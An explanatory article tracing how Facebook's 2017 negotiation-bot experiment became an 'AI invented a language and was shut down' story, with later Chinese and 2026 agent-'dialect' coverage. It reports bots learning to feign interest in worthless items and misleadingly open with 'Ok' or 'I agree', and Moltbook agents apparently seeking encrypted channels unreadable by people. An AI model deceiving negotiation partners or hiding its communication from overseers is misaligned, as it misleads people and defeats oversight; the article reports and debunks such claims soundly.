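# The 2017 Chinese news story that Facebook's AIs invented a language and were urgently shut down

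## What Facebook's researchers did and what the bots said

In the summer of 2017, Chinese news sites, web portals and accounts on the microblogging service Weibo reported that two Facebook chatbots called Bob and Alice had created a language humans could not understand, and that Facebook had urgently shut them down. English-language outlets had already reported the story with growing alarm. The story was based on a real experiment in teaching programs to negotiate. Facebook AI Research (FAIR), the company's laboratory, ran the experiment with researchers from the Georgia Institute of Technology and published it in June 2017.

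### The bargaining game

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) wanted a program that could negotiate in ordinary English. They gave it a game in which two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls and have to divide it. Each player has a private list of what the objects are worth. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, but the lists differ, so a hat might be worth 4 points to one player and 1 to the other. The researchers drew the values so that the two players could never both score 10.

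The players type messages to each other until one of them signals that they have a deal. Each then separately reports who gets what. If the reports match, each player scores the value of their share; otherwise, both score 0. The players may also give up after ten turns, which also scores 0. The messages themselves don't count toward the score, which explains most of what follows.

The team collected examples of people playing the game by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 15 cents a conversation, plus 5 cents for a perfect score. The workers produced 5,808 conversations covering 2,236 scenarios, each consisting of a pool of objects and two lists of values. The conversations averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each, and about 80% ended in agreement.

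The program that learned from these conversations was very small, even for 2017. It was a recurrent neural network, which reads and writes one word at a time and keeps a running summary of the conversation, in this case a list of 128 numbers. It learned all its English from people bargaining over items such as hats.

### Imitation, then practice for points

Training had two stages. The first was supervised learning, in which a program learns to imitate examples. The network received the objects, their values and the conversation so far, and had to predict the next word. After this stage, it wrote fluent English but bargained poorly because it compromised too readily.

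The second stage was reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to raise a score, called the reward. The program went through 4,086 simulated conversations with another program that had learned to imitate people. Such practice, often against a copy of the same program, is called self-play. After each conversation, the training procedure compared the program's score with its running average. It then made every word the program had produced somewhat more likely in future if the score was above the average, and less likely if it was below. Words near the end of the conversation counted for more. Each step back multiplied the credit by 0.95, so a word twenty steps before the last one received about 36% as much credit.

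FAIR also added a planning method called dialogue rollouts. Before each turn, the program drafts ten messages, simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sends the message with the best expected score.

### How the wording drifts

Language drift occurs when training rewards only a program's results and its wording gradually drifts away from normal human language. One of the conversations that Lewis and colleagues printed shows how this could start. The pool held one book, one hat and three balls. For the program, the book was worth 6, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. For its human partner, the book was worth 3, the hat 1 and each ball 2.

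The program opened by offering the balls in return for the hat and the book. The human refused and asked for only the book, which would have given the program 4 points. The program answered, "Ok. I will take the book and one hat," which begins like an acceptance but repeats its original demand. The human checked that the deal included all three balls, then agreed. The program scored 10 points and the human scored 6.

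This was a test against a live person, and the program learned nothing from it. If the same conversation had come up in training, with the running average at 6, the program's score of 10 would have been 4 points above average, and the update would have strengthened every word it had used, including the misleading "Ok". (The paper describes the program opening messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer, which human partners found frustrating.) If the program had instead written "book hat me me" and the partner had still reported the same division, the score would again have been 10, and the update would have strengthened those words in the same way.

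A partner that responds like an English speaker normally prevents this. A person who reads "book hat me me" may well report some other division, and then both sides get 0. The same goes for a program that has learned to imitate people and is no longer being trained. Odd wording therefore tends to lose points with such partners. Once training changes both programs, this constraint no longer applies. The partner also earns points when the reports match, so its responses shift towards whatever strings the first program happens to produce. Those strings then succeed more often, and the next update strengthens them further.

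In *Facebook's AI Invents New Language. End Times?*, a blog post from that July, dkasenberg (2017) was guessing at FAIR's design but had a good comparison for this. Two people who have each picked up some Vietnamese-sounding phrases from songs practise haggling with each other. If one says something meaningless and happens to get a good deal, they say it again next time, and neither knows enough Vietnamese to notice that it is meaningless.

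Lewis and colleagues at FAIR reported that "updating the parameters of both agents led to divergence from human language". Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. To guard against this divergence, they used reinforcement learning to train only one program and kept its partner as it was after imitation training. After every four reinforcement updates, they also made one supervised update on the human conversations, which pulled the wording back towards English.

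Two of the same researchers addressed the cause later that year. In the first design, a single set of parameters governed both what to propose and how to phrase it, so training the program to bargain better also changed its language. Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, separated these tasks. One part of the new program chose among 50 codes, each standing for a kind of message, and another part turned the code into English. Reinforcement learning could change only the part that chose. When they let it change the whole program, high scores came with poor language, because a program in self-play can find "uninterpretable sequences of tokens" that score well. People who bargained with the programs rated their language from 1 to 5. After reinforcement learning, the new design got 3.60, slightly above the older word-by-word design's 3.52,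 while human partners got 3.85.

### What the published programs could do

The team tested four versions against people on Mechanical Turk, on scenarios that none of the programs had seen.

| Version | Average score, program vs human | Conversations ending in a deal | Average score in completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 vs 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 vs 7.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 vs 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 vs 7.5 |
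| Imitation with rollouts | 5.2 vs 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 vs 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 4.6 vs 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 vs 7.1 |

The last version outscored its human partners, but more than four in ten of their conversations ended without a deal. People often chose to get nothing rather than give in to an opponent that kept rephrasing the same demand. Reinforcement learning on its own looks weaker in the results than in the paper's summary. Against people, it averaged fewer points than plain imitation overall, and more only in the deals it closed. Against the imitation program, the kind of partner it had practised on, it won by an average of 7.1 points to 4.2.

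With the safeguards on, the program's language drifted only slightly during reinforcement learning. The team measured perplexity, which shows how well a program predicts text that people wrote. A perplexity of 5 means that predicting the next word was, on average, as hard as choosing among five equally likely words, so a lower score means more human-like wording. On the test conversations, the imitation program scored 5.47 and the program after reinforcement learning scored 5.86. Lewis and colleagues note that some of this rise of about 7% may reflect different choices about what to propose rather than worse English. Few of the human partners seemed to realise that they were talking to a machine.

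The researchers also found that their programs feigned interest in items that were worthless to them. In one conversation, held in plain English, a program and a human had to divide four books, two hats and a ball. Only the hats were worth anything to the program, at 5 points each. It began by asking for everything except the ball, which the human had said was no use to them, though it was worth 2 points to them. When the human refused, the program gave up the books, kept the hats and scored 10. The researchers wrote that their programs had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". A program can learn to do this without any concept of lying, because asking for the books and then dropping them tends to end in a better division, and both the reward and the rollouts favour choices that lead to a good result.

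### The Bob and Alice transcript

The exchange that made the experiment famous appears in neither the paper nor the blog post that Facebook published with it. Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), which republished Adrienne LaFrance's 20 June article from *The Atlantic*, prints twelve lines of it. Bob begins with "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. Alice replies "balls have zero", followed by "to me" eight times and a final "to". The number of "i"s in Bob's later lines rises and falls. Alice's six turns contain only two different sentences, one about balls having zero and one about balls having a ball.

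Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told the fact-checking site Snopes that wording like this came from some early experiments in which the team rewarded the programs only for reaching their goal. After thousands of conversations, the programs were using words in ways that people would not. The transcript presumably dates from those runs, before the team added the safeguards. Dhruv Batra, a co-author from Georgia Tech, had already told the magazine *Fast Co. Design*, "There was no reward to sticking to English language."

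Batra also suggested that repetition might show quantity, so that if he said "the" five times, a listener could take him to want five copies of an item. "This isn't so different from the way communities of humans create shorthands," he said. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) similarly interprets Bob's "i i can i i i everything else" as an offer to take three objects and leave the rest. The anthropologist Handman (2023), in *Language at the Limits of the Human*, points out that many languages repeat a word to express increase. Malay has *rumah* for a house and *rumah rumah* for houses, and English speakers can stretch the vowel in "really" for emphasis. The programs may have been doing something similar with "to me". But she can make sense of "you i everything else" only by supplying missing words, and she thinks it is impossible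 to know why the programs began writing this way.

The counting theory is plausible for Bob but explains much less about Alice, whose replies hardly change while Bob's supposed bids go up and down. Nobody can check the theory, because the printed transcript omits the pool of objects, the two lists of values and the final division.

LaFrance thought the negotiation was going nowhere, but a spokesperson for the laboratory told her that conversations like this one sometimes still ended in successful deals. This is the one piece of evidence that the exchanges worked. It deserves some weight, but less than it might seem to, because the spokesperson gave no figure and was not describing this particular conversation. Some matches would also happen by luck. A pool of one book, one hat and three balls can be divided in only 16 ways (2 × 2 × 4), so two programs reporting divisions at random would agree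 about once in 16 tries. Programs that had fallen into a fixed habit, such as giving the hats to whoever speaks first, would agree far more often, even if their messages carried no information.

Some specialists suspected that the bots' conversation was close to noise. Xiangliang Zhang, a computer scientist at the Saudi university KAUST, was interviewed by the university and thought it could simply be the faulty output of two badly trained machines, which is common when training is incomplete. It reminded Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, of what Google Translate then produced when people entered nonsense.

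### Was it a language?

LaFrance put this question to Liberman, who published his full answers in *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. He said it was apparently reasonable to use the everyday word "language" for what the chatbots had, since people already call ones and zeros "machine language." He also considered whether it was like a new human language, such as a future version of English, and answered, "Probably not, though there's not enough information available to tell." He gave two reasons. The system existed only as text, whereas human languages are fundamentally spoken or gestured, and it was unclear whether it had anything like the words, phrases and sentence structures of a human language. The second reason seems stronger, since a code can exist only in writing and still have a grammar.

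The press could have taken the word "language" from Facebook, whose blog post said that when both programs kept learning, they "developed their own language for negotiating". Lewis told Snopes that the programs had, in some sense, "a simple language" for communicating with each other.

The claim that the bots created a language is defensible only if "language" is used loosely, as the researchers used it, to mean a shared habit of wording that was sometimes good enough to close a deal. The published lines show no grammar and no vocabulary beyond a handful of English words. "Created" also suggests that the bots had an aim, but training only strengthened whatever had come before a good score.

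### Could humans understand it?

A second paper from June 2017, also co-written by Batra, gives much better evidence of what such codes are like. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) built a guessing game for two programs. One program sees one of 64 possible objects, each with a colour, a shape and a style. The other has to find out two of those three properties. Each program may send only one symbol per round, for two rounds, and the symbols have no meaning at the start. Both programs gain a point for a correct guess and lose ten for a wrong one.

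The programs learned to play almost perfectly on the objects they trained with, whatever the rules about symbols. The codes they invented were mostly nothing like a human language. When each program had 64 symbols to choose from, the answering program largely ignored the questions and used a codebook in which a pair of symbols stood for a whole object. The pair 14 and 31, for example, meant a red filled triangle. Half of the conversation carried almost no information, yet the programs still scored perfectly, which is a good reason to be cautious about treating Bob and Alice's deals as evidence that their messages carried meaning.

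A codebook has no entries for new objects, and the programs got both properties of these objects right only 25.6% of the time. With 3 symbols for questions and 12 for answers, the figure rose to 38.5%, but the meaning of an answer now depended on the round. A compositional code, meaning one built from reusable parts, appeared only when the researchers cut the number of answer symbols to 4 and wiped the answering program's memory between rounds. In that code, symbol 1 always meant blue when the question was about colour. The success rate on new objects rose to 74.4%.

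Kottur and colleagues call most of these codes "decidedly not interpretable", but they worked out much of how each one functioned. They had every message, knew which object it concerned, and could run the game as often as they liked. FAIR was in the same position with its bargaining programs, since it had the conversations, the private values and the final reports. It published no attempt to decode the conversations. It wanted a program that could talk to people, so it changed the training instead.

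The drift did not surprise people in the field either. Lewis and colleagues cite two earlier papers from 2017 in which programs invented languages through reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported that its own programs often invented languages that lacked the compositional structure its researchers wanted. According to Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), Batra wrote on his Facebook page that the idea might sound alarming to outsiders but belonged to a well-established sub-field with publications going back decades.

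The claim that humans could not understand the language therefore overstates the difficulty. Lewis agreed that the wording was hard for people to follow, and a reader who has only the twelve lines in *The Atlantic* cannot decode them with any confidence. But the researchers had far more information, and there is no sign that they tried to decode the language and failed.

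## How English-language reports turned a training change into an emergency

Facebook announced its bargaining programs on 14 June 2017 without any sign of alarm. The blog post by Lewis and colleagues mentioned the programs' drift away from English twice, both times to explain how the team had prevented it, and offered the code to anyone. A news report from the same day, *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017), presented the work as a step towards a better digital assistant. Over the next seven weeks, journalists described the same precaution first as a tweak, then as a shutdown, and finally as a panic.

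### From "tweak" to "stopped"

Adrienne LaFrance of *The Atlantic* soon noticed what she called "a buried line" in Facebook's report. In *An Artificial Intelligence Developed Its Own Non-Human Language* (2017), she wrote that the researchers had to "tweak one of their models" to keep the bots speaking English. She found this wonderful and told readers who felt no awe to watch *Blade Runner*. In *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017), posted on 16 June, the Poetry Foundation saw great potential for poets.

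The Next Web's *Facebook's AI accidentally created its own language* (2017) followed on 19 June. It immediately qualified its headline with "well, kinda" and described the language as "mostly gibberish". LaFrance's second article, which Nextgov republished, came out the next day. By then some of her readers had found the news both interesting and frightening, but none of these June reports mentioned a shutdown.

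The word "stopped" appeared in the coverage on 14 July, when the design site *Fast Co. Design* published Wilson's (2017) *AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?* Two days later, Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* quoted the article's introduction: researchers had realised that their bots were chattering in a new language, and "Then they stopped it." In context, "it" means the chattering, but a hurried reader could easily think it meant the AI.

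Wilson had interviewed Batra and Lewis, and his article gave the real reason for the change. "Our interest was having bots who could talk to people," Lewis told him, and Wilson wrote that Facebook had therefore chosen to require plain English. Much of the article discussed whether machines should have their own languages. Wilson asked Facebook and other experts whether such languages might make servers or automated trading faster, but couldn't get a firm answer. He also oversold the bots, calling them possibly "the most sophisticated negotiation software on the planet", although people had often walked away from them without a deal.

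### Musk, Zuckerberg and the first "shut down"

On 15 July, the day after Wilson's article, Elon Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said on 24 July that talk of doomsday was "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on 25 July that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

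This probably explains why a June experiment became news at the end of July, though none of it concerned the bargaining bots. Snopes thought it was probably no coincidence that Musk's warning and the chatbot story were among the most popular news stories in the same month. The Canadian broadcaster Global News put a video about the feud at the top of its story, *Facebook pulls plug on AI bots*.

The change from "stopped" to "shut down" seems to have come from Digital Journal's *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language*, which relied on *Fast Co. Design*. Its opening circulated in two versions. In a July repost, *Researchers @ Facebook shut down AI that invented its own language* (2017), the researchers shut the system down "when they realized the AI was no longer using ...". In EEJournal's *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language* (2017), dated 28 July, they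 did so because it "prompted concerns we could lose control of AI". It is unclear which wording is older, but fear was being reported as a motive by 28 July at the latest.

PC Gamer's *Facebook kills AI that invented its own language because English was slow* credited Digital Journal and went further, saying that the researchers were "spooked" and that the AI had apparently "grown fed up" with the inconsistencies of English. Its last paragraph still gave Lewis's practical reason. Also on 28 July, IFLScience's *Facebook AIs Develop Their Own Language That No Human Can Understand* said the AI was so good at its job that "the plug was pulled".

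### The last weekend of July

BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, traced how the story reached India. Most Indian outlets took it from the wire agency IANS, which had relied on a *Tech Times* article from 30 July. That article linked to an *Inquisitr* article from the day before, which took the bots' conversation from *Fast Co. Design* and compared the case with Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

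The most widely repeated phrase came from *Tech Times*, which reported that Facebook had pulled the plug because "things got out of hand". It added that the AI had not begun shutting down computers around the world. The Indian site Gadgets 360 also reported, in *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand*, that the bots had "defied" their code.

IANS placed the incident days after Musk and Zuckerberg's quarrel, which is impossible because FAIR had described the training change on 14 June, a month before Musk spoke to the governors. The report also reused text from June. The Gadgets 360 article repeats The Next Web's remarks about bots that "deviate from the scripted norms" and are "incredibly crafty negotiators", but leaves out "well, kinda" and "mostly gibberish". TechSpective's *Facebook AI creates its own language in creepy preview* (2017), which shared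 its headline with an article in *Forbes*, also describes bots deviating from a script "without human input".

The word "panic" came from the headline of Wehner (2017), *Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI*, a story for the technology site BGR that Fox News also ran. The word doesn't appear in the text, where Wehner writes that Facebook was "forced to pull the plug" and had "no choice". Wehner ends by wondering whether "the events of this weekend" might change Zuckerberg's mind about AI, although the only events that weekend connected with the experiment were articles about it.

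British newspapers picked up the story on Monday 31 July. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) was one of the most widely shared reports that mistakenly presented the training change as the end of the bots. The same day, SiliconANGLE's *Facebook shuts down AI that made up its own stupid-sounding language* (2017) credited *Fast Co. Design* with reporting that Facebook had "pulled the plug", although Wilson had reported only that Facebook made the bots use English.

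*The Sun* followed just after midnight with *Facebook shuts off AI experiment where bots had spoken* (Beal and Jehring, 2017), which described the bots' sentences as "gibberish to watching scientists" and quoted Kevin Warwick, a British robotics professor, who called the episode a milestone and a danger. Its opening gave no motive for the shutdown. KFYO, a Texas radio station, supplied one in *Spooky Artificial Intelligence Experiment At Facebook Shut Down*, which cited *The Sun* and said the scientists "were frightened" because they could not understand the machines. The Australian television programme Seven News called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots*.

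### Tracing the copies through Bob's first line

Bob's opening line appears in more than one version, which helps to show who copied from whom. The June articles have "i can i i everything else", but Wilson's article in *Fast Co. Design* opened with "I can can I I everything else". The second "can" is probably a typing error. No June report contains it, so a later article that does almost certainly got it from *Fast Co. Design* or from a copy.

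Wehner's story has the second "can". So does The Santiago Times, whose text matches the *Tech Times* wording, and so does HotHardware's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After It Continued To Communicate*. (Despite its headline, the HotHardware text reports only that Facebook forced the bots to use English.)

A single "can" is less informative, because *Fast Co. Design* seems to have printed that version too, in an image. Simanaitis (2017), a blogger who reproduced images from its page, quoted the line with one "can". Gizmodo and The Mary Sue's *Artificial Intelligence Invents New Language Humans Can't Understand* both worked from Wilson's article and printed the same four lines of the transcript, with one "can", a capital letter at the start and no rows of full stops. They also repeated his description of the bots as a "generative adversarial network", a technique FAIR had not used, in which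 one network produces imitations and another tries to spot them.

| Bob's first line | Probable origin | Later reports with this version |
|---|---|---|
| "i can i i everything else", followed by full stops | June articles in The Next Web and *The Atlantic* | The Independent |
| "I can can I I everything else" | Text of *Fast Co. Design*, 14 July | Wehner, The Santiago Times, HotHardware |
| "I can i i everything else", without full stops | Image in *Fast Co. Design* | Digital Journal, PC Gamer, Gizmodo, The Mary Sue |

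The Independent printed the full June transcript, Liberman's doubts from his blog, and Batra's and Lewis's remarks to *Fast Co. Design*, so its writer had access to the practical reason for the change.

In the stories published before the corrections began, the quotations from Facebook's researchers seem to come from Wilson's interviews. Dozens of outlets reported a shutdown, but their number adds almost nothing to the evidence, because they all relied on a single article that didn't describe a shutdown.

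### Was anything shut down?

Lewis told Snopes that once the bots' English had drifted, "we stopped those experiments" and used additional techniques to get the bots to work as intended. But he said that "the project hasn't been shut down".

Batra had made the same distinction in a Facebook post that BOOM dates to 31 July. He wrote that changing the parameters of an experiment is "NOT the same as 'unplugging' or 'shutting ...". Business Standard quoted him as saying that if it were, researchers would be shutting down AI "every time they kill a job on a machine". A job is a running program, and researchers routinely stop a training job when the results look wrong, change a setting and start another.

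BOOM also asked Wilson, whose article had started the July coverage. He said he understood that Facebook had reprogrammed the bots to speak English, which had probably meant shutting them down for a moment, but that it was hard to be literal about it.

The outlets that corrected the story disagreed on whether "shut down" was accurate. Gizmodo wrote that Facebook "did indeed shut down the conversation", though not out of panic. The Register wrote that nobody had shut down any AI and that the researchers had fixed a software bug. "Bug" is a little misleading, since the training had worked as designed. USA Today rated the story "partly false" in 2021.

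"Shut down" was accurate only for some training runs. FAIR had finished the programs, tested them against people and published them before the first report of a shutdown. Two of the researchers published a new version later that year.

### Was it done in alarm?

"There was no panic," Lewis told Snopes. His statement deserves less weight than it might seem to, because Facebook's researchers had an interest in calming people down. It also repeats parts of Batra's post almost word for word, so the two men aren't independent witnesses.

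The evidence from before the scare is better. In June, FAIR explained the precaution in passing and released its code to the public, which frightened researchers would be unlikely to do. In mid-July, before anyone had accused the team of panicking, Lewis gave Wilson the same practical reason that he later gave Snopes. None of the alarmed reports quotes a frightened researcher. The claim that Facebook acted in alarm is false, and the reports show how writers added the alarm in stages.

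The Independent later corrected the opening of its report. *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (Kirkpatrick, 2017), a repost on the site Robohub, keeps the original opening, which begins "Facebook has shut down two artificial intelligences". The newspaper changed this to "Facebook abandoned an experiment", added a parenthesis explaining that the researchers had not panicked, and noted the amendment at the end, but left "shut down" in the headline.

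Other corrections had similar weaknesses. Business Standard's report of Batra's rebuttal repeated the claim that "things got out of hand" and several other sentences from the original story. IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking* explained that Facebook wanted bots that could deal with humans, then immediately quoted Warwick's warning that such bots "could be lethal".

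Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher who was about to join Carnegie Mellon University, told The Register that the bots were "no more sentient than a bowl of noodles". He held large corporate laboratories partly responsible for the hype because they promoted their results so aggressively. In June, Liberman had suggested on Language Log that the bots' language was "a sort of PR stunt built on an experimental accident".

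### The worry about machines that people can't read

Warwick imagined two military robots, one proposing an action and the other agreeing, in a code that no human could follow. His concern didn't depend on anyone at Facebook having panicked. In NTD's *Facebook AI incident feels like the Terminator, expert says*, the technology consultant Kate Adamson drew a comparison with high-frequency trading, in which programs already trade with each other on the stock market.

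This is a reasonable argument against giving such programs weapons or money without a way to check what they are doing, but it has little to do with two programs that could only divide up books, hats and balls. NTD also wrongly reported that the Facebook conversation was the first of its kind to become public. OpenAI had published research in March on bots that invented a language. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student who was an intern at OpenAI, told The Register that this was a "very general phenomenon" and "nothing to be concerned about", because the tasks were limited and the codes simple.

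A more modest version of the worry fits the experiment better. Despite its headline, SlashGear's *Facebook's AIs Made Their Own Language, But Researchers Killed It* pointed out that people who can't read what programs are telling each other will find it hard to judge how well they work. Gizmodo mocked the panic but agreed that there were "probably good reasons" to keep machines from developing unreadable languages, and noted that such a system might be hard to debug. FAIR did choose readable bots, but the reason it gave was that people would have to talk to them.

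### The story in 2026

In June 2017, Liberman was willing to bet "a substantial sum" that the bots and their way of communicating would have no direct descendants in ten years. But the story about them came up again in February 2026 because of Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents may post and humans may only watch. Some agents appeared to be asking for encrypted channels that people couldn't read, and news sites again warned of machines inventing a secret language.

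Batra, who had since left Facebook and co-founded an AI agent company, told Kahn at *Fortune* that it was like "seeing that same movie play out over and over again". He said people wanted to find intentions in behaviour that had a mechanical explanation.

Unlike the 2017 bots, which drifted from English during training, the Moltbook agents ran on finished language models that were no longer learning from what they did. Kahn thought they were probably writing what a bot on such a forum could be expected to write, given all the science fiction in their training data. That data no doubt also included the 2017 news coverage, and Batra called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo". Some of the evidence was also poor. A researcher who examined three of the most widely shared screenshots about private communication linked two to people marketing AI messaging apps and found that the third showed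 a post that had never existed.

Kahn wrote that agents that keep learning by trial and error might well develop private codes if they have to cooperate, and that people would struggle to decipher and monitor them. He considered Moltbook already dangerous for the more ordinary reason that its agents could act on their users' computers and the site was full of security holes.

The old version was still circulating on 21 September 2026, when the Spanish news site *Qué!* published *Bob y Alice* (Servente, 2026). The headline described the article as the true story of the two AIs that Meta, now the name of Facebook's parent company, had "switched off" (*apagó*, in quotation marks) for speaking in their own code, and of why they endanger humanity today. According to the much calmer summary beneath it, AI can surprise us even when it does nothing extraordinary, which is exactly what had happened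 in the summer of 2017.

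## The Chinese headlines of 2017 and the similar reports of 2026

The phrase associated with the Chinese version of the Bob and Alice story is 紧急关停 (jǐnjí guāntíng), "urgently shut down". A brief search in December 2026 found none of the original Chinese articles from 2017, so it is unclear which outlets used the phrase, which foreign reports they relied on, how far the story spread, and which version of Bob's first line they printed. The wording of that line would have helped to identify their English source. The search was too small to show that the articles have disappeared, and it did not cover Chinese rebuttals.

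In the phrase 紧急关停, 紧急 means "urgent" or "emergency", as in the Chinese term for an emergency exit. 关停 means "shut down", and is used when a government closes a polluting factory or a company closes an online service. Together the words suggest that something running had become dangerous and someone had to act at once.

### Was the urgency a Chinese addition?

English-language reports contained plenty of urgent language that Chinese outlets could have translated. Wehner's headline used the word "panic", and Arab News reported that Facebook was "forced to shut down an experiment" and that its scientists shut the robots down when they realised what had happened.

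| Claim | FAIR's paper and blog post | *Fast Co. Design* | Alarmed English-language reports | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bots created a language | They "developed their own language for negotiating" | AI "is inventing languages" | AI "invented its own language" | The bots created a language |
| Humans could not understand it | "Divergence from human language" | "Humans can't understand" | "No human can understand", in IFLScience | Humans could not understand it |
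| Facebook shut the bots down | The team trained only one of the two programs | "Then they stopped it", about the chattering | "Shut down", "pulled the plug" | 关停, "shut down" |
| It did so urgently | No urgency, and free code for anyone | No urgency, and a practical reason | "Panic", "out of hand", and "forced" in Arab News | 紧急, "urgently" |

All four claims therefore existed in English, so Chinese writers could have got the whole story by translation. They may still have added something themselves, since only their own articles could show which sources they used.

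The phrase "urgently shut down" leaves no room for the real reason, but readers of the English reports had some chance of finding it. The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language* wrongly announced that researchers had closed the project, though it soon explained that they had made a programming mistake and quoted Batra on the missing reward for English.

In the same days that summer, the Chinese internet company Tencent removed two chatbots, BabyQ and XiaoBing, after they gave politically awkward answers. Reuters and other foreign media mentioned the Facebook case in their reports on the removal, but it is unclear whether Chinese outlets also linked the two. The cases have little in common, because the problem with Tencent's bots was what they said, which people could easily understand.

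### The "dialect" reports of September 2026

A similar story reached Chinese readers nine years later, and this time the articles are easy to find. 新浪财经's *AI演化出自己的方言且人类看不懂* (2026), or "AI has evolved its own dialect and humans can't understand it", appeared under a Weibo hashtag on the finance pages of the portal Sina on 26 September 2026. The two-sentence text, credited to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that an American AI laboratory had found agents working together in a virtual "society" chatting in a surreal "dialect", and that "the key point is that humans can't understand it at all". It added that global action on governing AI was urgent because AI might be slipping out of human control.

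The item did not name the laboratory or give any numbers. About an hour and a half later, the news site Jiemian (界面) carried the same text on Sina under the headline *美国一家AI实验室：AI演化出自己的方言* (2026). This headline attributed the claim to the laboratory and left out the part about humans not understanding the dialect.

Nobody shuts anything down in the 2026 story. It calls for urgent action by governments, whereas the 2017 headlines described urgent action that Facebook had supposedly taken.

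Two days later, Sina ran a longer item, 新浪财经's *AI自创的方言人类读不懂* (2026) ("Humans can't read the dialect AI created for itself"), which named the laboratory as 涌现, the Chinese word for "emergence". One of its examples was a sentence about a sheet of paper that had eaten three ice-cold hands and become more honest each time. The writer then asked, "Did you understand that? If not, you're human."

The translation caused some of the difficulty. The English sentence, written by an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude, was about "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The agents used "cold hands" for independent reviewers, so the sentence meant that a document had survived three independent reviews and improved after each. In English, a paper can be a document, but the Chinese version used 一张……纸, a physical sheet of paper, and 冰冷, cold to the touch. The Sina item explained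 "cold hands" correctly a few lines later, which somewhat undermines its headline.

The same item also reported, citing China's Ministry of State Security, that agents linked to OpenAI had taken over a German programmer's wiki in May and June and posted more than 10,000 messages there. It then raised the question of whether humans could still control AI when AIs were banding together. The agents on the wiki had no connection with the ones that wrote about cold hands.

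Not all Chinese-language coverage was like this. 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a financial site's news flash crediting Bloomberg, described the language as 难以理解, "hard to understand", which is more accurate than "can't". In Taiwan, the headline of 沈 (2026), *AI開始講「天書」！自創暗語人類看嘸*, said that humans could not understand the agents' code words, but the opening paragraph described them as increasingly difficult to understand.

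Western headlines were at least as dramatic, and they came ten days before CCTV's item. On 16 September, Tech Times UK published *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026), and Euronews published *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). The same day, Argentina's *La Nación* published *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* (Fernández de Lis, 2026), with a headline adding that the agents had invented the language "para dejar fuera a los humanos" (to keep humans out). Neither of the CCTV-based items contains that claim.

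### What the laboratory did

Emergence, a New York company, runs a simulation called Emergence World. Its inhabitants are AI agents, programs built on large language models that can use tools and work on tasks for days. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), each agent has a role, a memory and access to more than 120 tools, including web browsing and running code. The agents earn and spend a currency, vote, and can amend their constitution. The simulation also gives them real news and the current weather in New York.

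Emergence published two experiments, and some reports mixed them up. The earlier one put 50 agents into five worlds for 15 days. *Emergence AI发布Emergence World测试* (2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), covered this experiment and focused on crime and survival. The ten agents running on one Claude model committed no crimes, while those running on xAI's Grok committed 183 and were all dead within four days.

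The later experiment ran 80 agents in eight worlds for 16 days. In seven of the worlds, all ten agents used the same model, and the eighth mixed models from different companies. The agents made more than 850,000 calls to the models. This time, Emergence also gave the agents a central bank and a reputation system.

The dialect comes from the later experiment. Several of the quoted phrases came from agents running on models by DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral, none of which took part in the earlier one. The longer Sina item wrongly attributed the dialect to the earlier run, with its five worlds and 15 days. This mistake leaves out a possible explanation for some of the vocabulary. SmarterArticles points out that agents that can lose their reputation have more reason to invent words about trust.

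Many of the new expressions were about trust and checking. "The ledger remembers" was a warning that past actions would count against an agent, and the agents used it roughly 5,000 times. "Name-first" meant taking personal responsibility for a claim. A "cold read", which appeared 1,472 times in the mixed world, was a check by someone with no stake in the result. A "clean null" was a verified absence of any signal, which counted as evidence rather than missing data.

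### Could humans understand the "dialect"?

Human reviewers could not follow about 55% of the messages in the Gemini world, about 50% in the world running on OpenAI's model, more than 40% in the Claude world and about 20% in the DeepSeek world. TIC's en la Web's *Lo que Emergence World 2 enseña sobre agentes de IA* (2026) reports that the share was below 5% in both the Qwen and Mistral worlds and that the Grok world did not last half the experiment.

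These figures contradict "humans can't understand it at all". Even in the Gemini world, reviewers could follow nearly half of the messages, and in two others they could follow almost everything. Qwen is a Chinese model, as is DeepSeek, so CCTV could have told its audience that the models made in China were among the easier ones to read. (Nobody should make much of that ranking. Emergence ran each world only once, so the differences may partly reflect habits that one group of ten agents happened to fall into.)

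The 55% is still striking, but it is hard to interpret without a baseline. An outsider reading the messages of a hospital ward or a trading desk would also fail to follow many of them. The reviewers were similarly reading conversations whose participants had spent days building up shared references.

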